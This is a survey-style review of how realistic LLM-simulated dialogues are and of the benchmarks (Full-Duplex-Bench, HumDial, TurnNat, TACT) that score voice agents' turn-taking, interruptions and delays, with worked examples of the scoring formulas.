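GPT-4 and Claude imitated the previous turn far more than people did, and they did so more as the call went on. In one GPT-4 set, 24% of turns began with "absolutely". Long turns may explain some of the similarity, because they have more room for shared content. The two models with short turns were also the closest to people.

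The models didn't use small linking words as people do, even when asked to include them. In one Claude set, 77% of turns began with "oh". People often say "uh-huh" and nothing else, but the models tended to follow it with a full turn, so it didn't work as a backchannel.

The simulated openings were too uniform. Nearly all included "how are you", compared with fewer than 30% of the real ones. "Okay", which people use to move from greetings to the topic, appeared in 94% of real openings and almost never in simulated ones. It also appeared in 83% of real closings but was almost absent from simulated ones. In closings, it helps both callers establish that they are ready to stop. Some simulated callers ended by arranging to meet, although they were supposed to be strangers.

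Mayor and colleagues then showed people excerpts of about 400 words. Participants judged 64% of the real excerpts and 29% of the simulated ones to be human. For excerpts of only four turns, the figures were 44% and 38%, which was not a significant difference. Among the long excerpts, those from Vicuna and Wayfarer were least often judged human, at 18% and 16%, although these models were closest to people in turn length and similarity. There were only five excerpts from each, but the result suggests that a simulation can match human conversation on several averages and still read as artificial.

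All four models are old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. The study also can't show whether writing a call all at once helps, because the models that did so differed from those that wrote one turn by turn.

### Misunderstandings and interruptions in simulated meetings

In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) tested how the writing method affected the conversations produced by the same model. They took 300 extracts from real meetings and debates, gave models the preceding 30 turns and a summary of the earlier conversation, and had them write the next 30 turns. They used another model, o4-mini, to check for ten imperfections, including misunderstandings, evasive answers, repetition and interruptions, and to rate the consistency of each conversation from 1 to 10.

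| | Consistency (1–10) |
|---|---|
| People | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1, all 30 turns at once | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1, one turn at a time | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.1, all at once, told to include imperfections as often as people do | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1, one at a time, with the same instruction | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1, one at a time, after training on human conversations | 5.3 |

The whole scripts contained almost none of the imperfections, and directly asking for them added very few. When the dialogue was generated one turn at a time, the same request produced far too many. Without the request, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 were also too consistent. So a whole script may have turn lengths closer to people's, as in the telephone study, but leave out much of the trouble that people have to resolve.

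The trained model almost matched the human rating, but for the wrong reasons. It repeated itself too much, and in one passage three participants did nothing but agree for five turns. The evidence on interruptions is weaker than the rest because o4-mini found only 12 interruptions in a sample where human annotators found about 33.

Models also write overly long turns when they take over just one role in a real group. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared 199 turns by human project managers with what Llama-3.1-8B wrote at the same points. The human turns averaged 23.5 words and the model's 38.5.

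### Measuring who takes part

To check how evenly people participate, a researcher can calculate the entropy of their shares. If *pᵢ* is the share of turns that participant *i* takes,

*H* = Σᵢ *pᵢ* × log₂(1/*pᵢ*)

| Participant | Equal shares | Contribution to *H* | Unequal shares | Contribution to *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 0.50 | 45% | 0.52 |
| Ben | 25% | 0.50 | 30% | 0.52 |
| Cleo | 25% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.46 |
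| Dev | 25% | 0.50 | 5% | 0.22 |
| Total | | 2.00 bits | | 1.72 bits |

The maximum entropy for four people is 2 bits. The unequal group's 1.72 bits is what about 3.3 equally active people would produce (2^1.72 ≈ 3.3). The drop from 2 bits looks small even though Ana takes nine times as many turns as Dev, so a report should also give each person's share of turns.

Studies of human groups use other measures. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an average Gini coefficient of about 0.19, on a scale that starts at 0 for equal shares and approaches 1 when one member of a large group does everything. The unequal group above has a coefficient of about 0.33. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) uses the variance in the number of turns, which depends on how long the conversation is. If the members of the unequal group take 9, 6, 4 and 1 of 20 turns, the variance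 is 8.5. With the same shares of 40 turns, the variance is 34, but the entropy and Gini coefficient don't change.

The choice of what to count matters as much as the formula. If four agents speak in rotation but average 90, 60, 40 and 10 words per turn, the entropy is 2 bits when counting turns and 1.72 bits when counting words.

### What fixed rotation hides

When a program gives agents turns in fixed rotation, they speak equally often because of the program, so the equal count isn't evidence about how the group would behave. Suppose four friends are deciding whether to book a cottage, and Dev knows it has no heating but is reluctant to spoil the plan. In a real group, Ana might do most of the talking while Dev says nothing, and the friends would book the cottage. With fixed rotation, Dev has to speak every fourth turn, so the information probably comes out and the group appears to decide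 more wisely than it would have. If Dev says "Sounds good" instead, someone who would have stayed silent appears to support the plan. Every agent also finishes each turn, so nobody loses an argument by being cut off.

Equal turns don't produce equal influence. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one debate multiple-choice questions, with each speaking once per round for four rounds. Among questions where the two sides initially disagreed and the group ended up adopting one side's answer, the group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% and 66.4%, respectively. The entropy of the turn distribution was log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in both orders, so it didn't reflect the 21-point difference in influence.

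The effect of speaking order can fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six orders of a neutral agent, a Republican and a Democrat. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, early attitudes shifted towards whichever partisan spoke first, but attitudes in the closing remarks tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

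Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the order. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reverses the order of participants' arguments between the first and second rounds. This helps balance the advantage of position, but everyone still has to speak. Studying dominance or withdrawal requires agents that can stay silent, and studying interruption requires agents that can start before somebody else has finished.

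### When plausible content is enough

Many simulations don't need realistic turn-taking. *Emergent Crowds Dynamics from Language-Driven Multi-Agent Interactions* (Liu, Shatzel and colleagues, 2025) animates a university club fair with 50 characters. When characters come within 1.5 metres of each other, a model can write a conversation for up to six of them in a single call. In one case, a staff member mentions free T-shirts at another stand, and two visitors change direction and walk there together. For the animation, the visitors only have to learn about the T-shirts and move accordingly, so their conversation doesn't need realistic pauses or murmurs of "mm-hm".

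The same applies to background characters in a game, or to invented discussions used to test whether a program can summarise an argument. Plausible content is enough when changing the order or timing of the speakers' turns would not change the result. Researchers can test this by rerunning the simulation with a different rule for allocating turns. If the result changes, it depends partly on the rule. Even at the club fair, a researcher measuring how fast the news about the T-shirts spread would have to consider who gets to speak.

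When someone speaks can also be part of what they communicate, as in Mafia. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) describes agents for Werewolf, a similar game, that use inner thoughts to time their remarks.

Dialogues used to teach turn-taking need realistic turns. Penzo and colleagues suggest using their debates to train smaller models to predict the next speaker or the addressee. Participants in the debates wrote to more of the others and had more back-and-forth exchanges than participants in 13,714 real chats of the same size from a software help channel. Penzo and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, and it may be one for a model that has to handle unusual groups. But some of the difference comes from the instructions, which required the first message to address everyone. A model trained only on these debates would also learn who speaks next in debates generated by Qwen, which may not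 match who speaks next among people.

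## Testing whether an agent takes turns well

An agent is right to start speaking when the user has finished, but saying the same words half a second earlier, while the user is only pausing, is an interruption. A tester therefore has to decide what the agent should do at each moment before scoring its turn-taking.

### A procedure for an evaluator

Suppose a restaurant wants to test a telephone agent that takes bookings. An evaluator could work as follows:

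1. Choose the setting. Collect or record calls like the ones the agent will get, with the caller and the agent on separate channels.
2. Define the wanted behaviour for each kind of event.
3. Measure the timing, meaning when each side starts and stops speaking.
4. Judge the content. An agent that falls silent as soon as the caller says "sorry, five of us" has still failed if it books a table for four.
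5. Test with people, because recordings can't show whether callers get what they want.

The table applies the second and third steps to six events.

| Event | What the agent should do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The caller pauses after "a table for four on" | Stay silent, or say "mm-hm" | How often the agent takes the floor |
| The caller finishes the request | Reply | How often the agent takes the floor, and how soon |
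| The caller says "sorry, five" while the agent is talking | Stop and deal with the change | Time until it stops, time until it replies, and the size of the booking |
| The caller says "mm-hm" while the agent is talking | Carry on | Whether it carries on |
| The caller speaks to a friend | Not answer | Whether it answers |
| A television is on near the caller | Ignore it | Whether it answers |

### The takeover rate

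Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, introduced the most widely used measure for the first two events:

takeover rate = occasions on which the agent takes the floor ÷ all occasions tested

An agent that speaks at 17 of 100 mid-turn pauses and 95 of 100 turn ends has takeover rates of 0.17 and 0.95. The rate should be low at pauses and high at turn ends, so neither number means much alone. *DuplexCascade* (2026) combines them into one accuracy figure, using 1 minus the rate wherever the agent should not take the turn.

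| Agent | Rate at pauses | Rate at turn ends | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| One that always speaks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One that never speaks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

This average depends on the mix of occasions. The first Full-Duplex-Bench has three sets of recordings in which the agent should hold back and two in which it should speak. An agent that never speaks would score 0.60 on a plain average over all five, higher than Freeze-Omni's 0.49, calculated from its published rates. Averaging within each kind of occasion first, and then averaging the two results, would keep the mix from affecting the score.

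A system can also achieve a high rate at turn ends by speaking at almost any silence. In *D2* (2026), the full-duplex version of Qwen3-Omni took the floor at 99.2% of turn ends, but also at about 79% of pauses in synthetic speech. The paper's table subtracts the second rate from 100 so that higher is better, and a reader who missed this would mistake the reported 21.3 for a low rate of speaking at pauses.

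Average delay has a similar weakness. According to *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026), Full-Duplex-Bench counts any start before the end of the user's turn as a delay of zero. Suppose one agent always replies after 200 ms, while another cuts in early half the time and otherwise replies after 400 ms. Both average 200 ms. Counting early starts as zero may partly explain very short delays, such as the 70 ms for the research version of PersonaPlex.

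### What Full-Duplex-Bench feeds the system

The first version plays a sound file to the system, records the output and uses a speech recogniser to produce a transcript with the time of each word.

| Situation | Recordings | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Pause within a turn | 216 and 137 | Real video calls; synthetic speech |
| End of a turn | 119 | Real video calls |
| Long turn that invites backchannels | 55 | The recordings that Umair and colleagues played to 118 listeners |
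| Interruption by the user | 200 | Synthetic speech |

Lin and colleagues compare the timing of the system's backchannels with that of the 118 listeners in 200 ms windows. For interruptions, GPT-4o also grades the relevance of the reply from 0 to 5.

Some of these choices make the test easier than it looks. The pauses selected from the video calls last 0.4 to 1 second, and five seconds of silence follow each finished turn. A plain silence timer set slightly above one second should therefore get nearly perfect takeover rates on the real recordings, and only its delay would count against it. The interrupting speech comes seven seconds after the user's previous utterance, so if the system has already finished a short reply, the user's speech doesn't interrupt anything.

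The definition of a backchannel matters too. Here it must last less than a second and contain at most one word, so "yeah, right" counts as taking the floor. *TurnBench* (2026), which runs 14 systems under one protocol, criticises full-duplex tests because each defines backchannels, fillers and interruptions in its own way.

Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, turned to speech that overlaps with the agent's. While the system is talking, it hears an interruption, a backchannel, the user speaking to someone else, or a different person in the background. The researchers made the last two quieter and added echo to suggest distance. They measured two intervals:

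stop latency = moment the agent stops − moment the user's overlapping speech starts

response latency = moment the agent speaks again − moment that speech ends

GPT-4o then classified the agent's behavior from the transcript as responding to the overlapping speech, resuming what it was saying, expressing confusion or something else. The agent should respond to interruptions and resume after any other overlapping speech. The table shows how often three commercial systems of the time did so, with the unweighted average of the four figures.

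| System | Responded to an interruption | Resumed after a backchannel | Resumed after speech to someone else | Resumed after background speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% | 63.8% |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 77.5% |

These models are now old, but the trade-off between them is still useful to know. GPT-4o Realtime stopped within about a quarter of a second for almost anything, while Amazon's Nova Sonic mostly kept talking. One scoring rule is also debatable, because it rewards an agent that keeps talking when a caller turns away to ask a friend something. A restaurant employee would probably wait until the caller was listening again.

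The second version replaces the recording with a live examiner, another voice model that conducts a task over several turns. According to *EchoChain* (2026), the examiner scores whether the system handles corrections and keeps track of details such as names. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) describes the third version as using only recordings of real people. The speakers hesitate and correct themselves while making requests that require several tool calls.

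### FD-Bench and the HumDial challenge

FD-Bench is a separate test by different researchers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* that the two similar names have repeatedly caused confusion. In *FD-Bench* (2025), a language model writes the user's lines and a synthesiser speaks them, with frequent interruptions and added noise. The scores cover how often the system handles an interruption, how early or late it replies, and how a language model rates the reply. The systems tested had trouble with both interruptions and noise.

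Synthetic speech makes it easy to time an interruption exactly, but the synthetic voice doesn't react to the speech it interrupts. For the HumDial challenge, a competition held at a speech-processing conference in 2026, Wang, Xue and colleagues had professional actors perform scripts in Chinese and English that a language model had written. The resulting test, HumDial-FDBench, extends Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 and is described in *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026).

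The interruptions include follow-up questions, objections, requests to repeat something, changes of topic and orders to stop. A "rejection" score covers speech that the system should not answer, or not yet: backchannels, pauses, other people's voices and remarks to somebody else. The final score is

0.4 × interruption + 0.4 × rejection + 0.2 × delay score

| System | Interruption | Rejection | Average delay (s) | Final score |
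|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie asr, the winner | 79.3 | 72.2 | 1.26 | 76.6 |
| Badcat, second | 89.7 | 57.8 | 1.63 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.8 | 36.5 | 1.30 | 62.3 |
| HelloWorld, seventh | 51.3 | 36.3 | 0.62 | 55.0 |
| Freeze-Omni | 29.6 | 50.2 | 2.58 | 43.8 |
| Moshi | 35.4 | 22.8 | 2.88 | 34.5 |

Cookie asr won because it ignored irrelevant speech much better than the others, not because it was the fastest or the best at handling interruptions. It is a chain of separate modules, so being full-duplex did not guarantee a model a better score on this test. HelloWorld replied fastest but finished below the organisers' baseline system.

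The weights are a judgement about what matters, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones. A system's delay score also depends on the other systems entered, because the fastest gets 100, the baseline gets 60, and the rest are placed between or below them on a logarithmic scale. If someone entered a system with an average delay of 0.3 seconds, Cookie asr's delay score would fall from 79.9 to about 73 without any change in its behaviour.

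### Scoring an agent by its likeness to people

A test built from separate events leaves out the rest of the conversation. A model trained on human conversation can instead be used to judge a whole dialogue. *Talking Turns* (2025) uses such a model to predict turn-taking events, such as a change of speaker or a backchannel, and checks whether the agent did what the model predicted. In a study with users, the voice systems of the time sometimes failed to speak when they should have, interrupted too aggressively and rarely gave backchannels. Lin and colleagues object that a model trained on one collection of conversations may not suit other kinds of conversation.

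Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *TurnNat*, published in July, use a predictor of the same kind as Voice Activity Projection, which forecasts who will be speaking over the next two seconds. The program works in four steps:

1. It finds every point where someone starts or stops speaking, and takes the two seconds before each one.
2. At each moment in those two seconds, it looks up the probability *P* that the predictor gave to what the two people actually did next, and calculates −ln *P*. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a high number means unusual timing.
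3. It averages these numbers for each point.
4. It combines the points into one score: naturalness = −(½ × average of all points + ½ × average of the worst quarter).

The last step keeps a few bad moments from getting lost in the average of a long, smooth conversation. Suppose six of eight points score 1 and the other two score 5. The average of all eight is 2, the average of the worst quarter is 5, and the naturalness score is −3.5. If all eight points scored 2, the overall average would be the same, but the naturalness score would be −2.

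To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 clips of natural conversation and damaged the timing in one of five ways. They delayed a reply, moved it earlier, removed it, inserted someone else's turn into a speaker's pause, or added two or three backchannels. The best version of TurnNat scored the original above the damaged version in 88% of pairs. It did best on late replies (95%) and worst on inserted turns (81%).

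Native English speakers who heard 150 of the pairs preferred the original in only 70% of their judgements, so TurnNat seems to detect some changes that listeners didn't notice or didn't mind. It was much less accurate across different conversations, ranking a random original above a random damaged clip about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An evaluator could use it to compare two versions of an agent in the same dialogue, but a single score is not a reliable grade. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested it on conversations between people and AI, and it can't detect when a well-timed reply makes no sense.

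### The latest published scores

In May 2026, Thinking Machines published results for its own model and several competitors under the name "FD-bench". The four overlap scenarios it lists for version 1.5 are the ones in Full-Duplex-Bench, so the scores almost certainly come from that test. The systems received recorded audio.

| System | Delay after a finished turn, version 1 (s) | Average, version 1.5 (0–100) | Tool tasks completed at the first attempt, version 3 |
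|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 | 77.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 | 54.3 | 48% |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | 0.59 | 48.3 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 | 45.5 | 48% |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 | 46.8 | 52% |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, extra-high reasoning | 1.63 | 47.8 | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 2.14 | 39.0 | 50% |

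Thinking Machines' lead in version 1.5 is large. The company says its model did well in all four scenarios, which matters because an average can hide a failure in one of them. Nova Sonic's plain average was 77.5 even though it failed to respond to three quarters of interruptions. The version 3 result is harder to interpret because the company ran that test with its background model switched on. Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, criticises the use of an added reasoning model here and calls parts of the release "slightly-questionable benchmark gaming". The combined score doesn't measure the live model alone, but it does reflect what a user would experience in a product that always includes the background model.

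On 10 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-Live-1 had improved on GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench, with large gains in both delay and interactive behaviour. This gain can't be added to the figures in the table, because Thinking Machines tested GPT-realtime-2.0, not 2.1, and Full-Duplex-Bench has several versions with no single obvious total. The result is strong evidence that OpenAI's full-duplex model takes turns better than its turn-based one, but it doesn't show whether GPT-Live-1 is better than Thinking Machines' model.

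The same system can get different delay figures in different tests. Shamsaie and Modarressi measured a delay of 0.31 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal reasoning, compared with 0.57 seconds in the table. The recordings, the network and the type of average can all change the result, so an evaluator should compare only systems that went through the same test.

OpenAI also had people hold matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes with GPT-Live and the old Advanced Voice Mode, and compare the two on turn-taking, interruptions, flow and overall preference. According to OpenAI, participants strongly preferred both GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini to the old mode.

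### Where these tests fall short

A recorded user can't react to the agent. If the agent cuts in after "a table for four on", a real caller might stop, object or give up, but the recording goes on to "Friday". The evaluator can count the interruption but can't see how it would have affected the conversation. The live examiner in the second Full-Duplex-Bench does react, but *EchoChain* points out that it adapts to each system, so it may interrupt two systems at different moments and about different things. *Instruct-FD* adds that the examiner is itself a voice model, whose own turn-taking limits what it can test. It makes sense to use recordings to compare systems fairly and live conversation to see what happens after a mistake.

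Averages also hide rare but serious mistakes. An agent that interrupts at only 2% of pauses still has a 64% chance of interrupting at least once in a conversation with 50 pauses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The harm depends on where it interrupts. A needless "okay" after a caller's greeting does little harm, but cutting the caller off after "no nuts, because" could hurt someone. An evaluator should listen to the worst cases and report them separately.

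Tests often focus more on the timing of a reply than on its content. *EchoChain* notes that the early versions of Full-Duplex-Bench don't test whether a system reasons correctly after an interruption, for instance by updating a plan when the user changes one condition. Thinking Machines made two tests that count a response only if it has the right meaning and comes within the right period. In one, the model has to speak at times the user has specified, and in the other it has to speak while the user is still talking.

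Most of these tests involve two people and few languages. When another person's voice appears in v1.5 and HumDial, the agent is mainly meant to ignore it, and only tests such as *Duplex-MPE* place the agent in a group. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) extends testing to several languages and subject areas. Speech-only tests also do not cover gaze or gesture. NVIDIA's *VideoFDB*, which uses 237 clips from real two-person video calls, found that current models that process both video and speech systematically miss these signals.

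### Judging silence and overlap by the speaker's intent

In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi challenged the assumption behind most of these scores, that an agent should reply quickly after a finished turn and should not speak before the turn ends. If Ana trails off with "So what would I even do in Leeds…", she may want an answer, want Ben to think about it, or be talking to herself, so Ben could reasonably reply at once, wait two seconds or say nothing. A listener who supplies a missing word before the turn ends may be helping.

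The TACT test contains 9,728 moments from conversations, mostly real ones between two people. At least three people judged what the speaker wanted at each moment, and a language model's estimate counted for 30% of the final judgement. The speaker most likely wanted an immediate answer at only 32% of the moments. At the others, the speaker was holding the floor, giving the listener something to reflect on, inviting a backchannel, asking a rhetorical question or abandoning the turn.

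The score compares the moment at which the agent responds with how people respond to a speaker who wants the same thing. In simplified form, with checks at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds,

score = 1 − average of (*F* − *A*)²

where *F* is the share of people who would have responded by that time, and *A* is 1 if the agent has responded by then and 0 if not. Suppose that after a question that wants a quick answer, *F* is 0.78, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. After a question to reflect on, it is 0.12, 0.35, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.60, because some people never respond aloud.

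| Agent's behaviour | Wants a quick answer | Wants reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Replies after half a second | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Replies after 2.5 seconds | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Says nothing | 0.17 | 0.78 |

The full version works in continuous time, also covers the two seconds before the turn ends, and gives more weight to the times that matter most for each intent. It also has components for response length and overlap.

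None of the eleven systems came close to people, who scored 0.86. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 scored highest at 0.47, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was so close that their order is uncertain. GPT-Live was not tested. The systems tended to reply too quickly. People replied within a second to 78% of the turns that called for an immediate answer, 12% of those that called for reflection and 7% of rhetorical questions, while Moshi replied that fast to at least 95% of each kind. The systems also seldom responded before the end of a turn when the speaker invited it. People gave 63% of invited backchannels during the other person's turn, compared with 14% for PersonaPlex and less than 6% for the rest.

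The new score changed the ranking. Moshi replies so fast that it came second when the researchers scored the systems in the style of the first Full-Duplex-Bench, but it came tenth on TACT. The new score also agreed better with human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.46 for the older kind of score. A score that took intent into account but still marked each response as simply right or wrong reached 0.62, so both changes helped.

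People differ in how long they pause and how often they want a backchannel, so Shamsaie and Modarressi also gave each system a summary of the speaker's habits. Replacing it with the summary of someone with opposite habits hardly changed any system's timing, though people's timing varied with the speaker. The best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, while the human score barely varied.

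The general argument is convincing, since the 1974 rules already allow a listener to leave an opening unused. But the scores depend on guesses about what speakers wanted, and the earlier conversation left this ambiguous in 38% of cases. Human behavior may also be the wrong standard for an assistant. A friend can let a question about Leeds pass, but someone who asks an assistant the same question has probably opened the app to get an answer.

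### Whether human timing is the right goal

TurnNat, *Talking Turns* and TACT all reward an agent for behaving as people do with each other, and OpenAI describes its aim as "truly natural human–AI interaction". Imitating people has practical advantages. Users already know how to converse, and an agent whose gaps are as long as a person's won't accidentally sound reluctant. Human recordings also give evaluators a standard that doesn't depend on one company's taste.

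The argument against judging an agent by how closely its timing matches human conversation is that people may want something different from a machine. Kim and colleagues found that natural conversation was a poor guide to when people wanted an assistant to speak, and participants in the robot study didn't notice that the faster system was faster. If the agent is meant to serve the user, the evaluator has to measure whether its timing helped, and the most helpful timing sometimes isn't typical of human conversation.

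Language learners, for example, may need several seconds to find a word, and an agent that replies after a normal gap deprives them of practice. Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, told OpenAI that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems and gave them more time to think. This is a customer's result in a product announcement, but it measures whether learners get the time they need. The delay scores in Full-Duplex-Bench would favour a faster tutor even if learners spoke less.

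The older speakers whom Pinto and Belpaeme recorded typically made long pauses, and people with a stammer or a speech impairment may pause for much longer. An agent tuned to the average speaker would interrupt these people most. A fair test needs to include them and report their results separately, because an agent can score well on average and still be unusable for them.

Clear boundaries, such as the robot's red light or a required "yes" before the agent registers a deal, can be more useful than fluent ones. They aren't part of ordinary conversation, so they wouldn't raise a score that measures likeness to human conversation. An evaluator can test them by asking users what they thought the agent was doing at a given moment and comparing their answers with the record.

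Humanlike timing may also lead people to become attached to an agent. Quick replies and a well-placed "mhmm" make a conversation feel warmer, so agents that do well on these measures could increase emotional reliance. OpenAI tested GPT-Live for emotional reliance before launch and says it is monitoring this over the longer term. Comparisons of 5 to 10 minutes can show that people enjoy talking to the agent, but dependence would develop over weeks or months. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same users for that long and look at their sleep, their work and how much they still talk to other people, as well as how much they like the agent.

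Human timing and helpfulness usually don't conflict, because most users asking most questions are well served by a reply after a short gap. Where they do conflict, an assistant's developers have better reason to follow the user's needs and treat human timing as a default that the user can change. It is therefore worth testing whether an agent obeys a request such as "give me ten seconds before you answer". *Instruct-FD* identifies the lack of such a test as a gap in the other tests.
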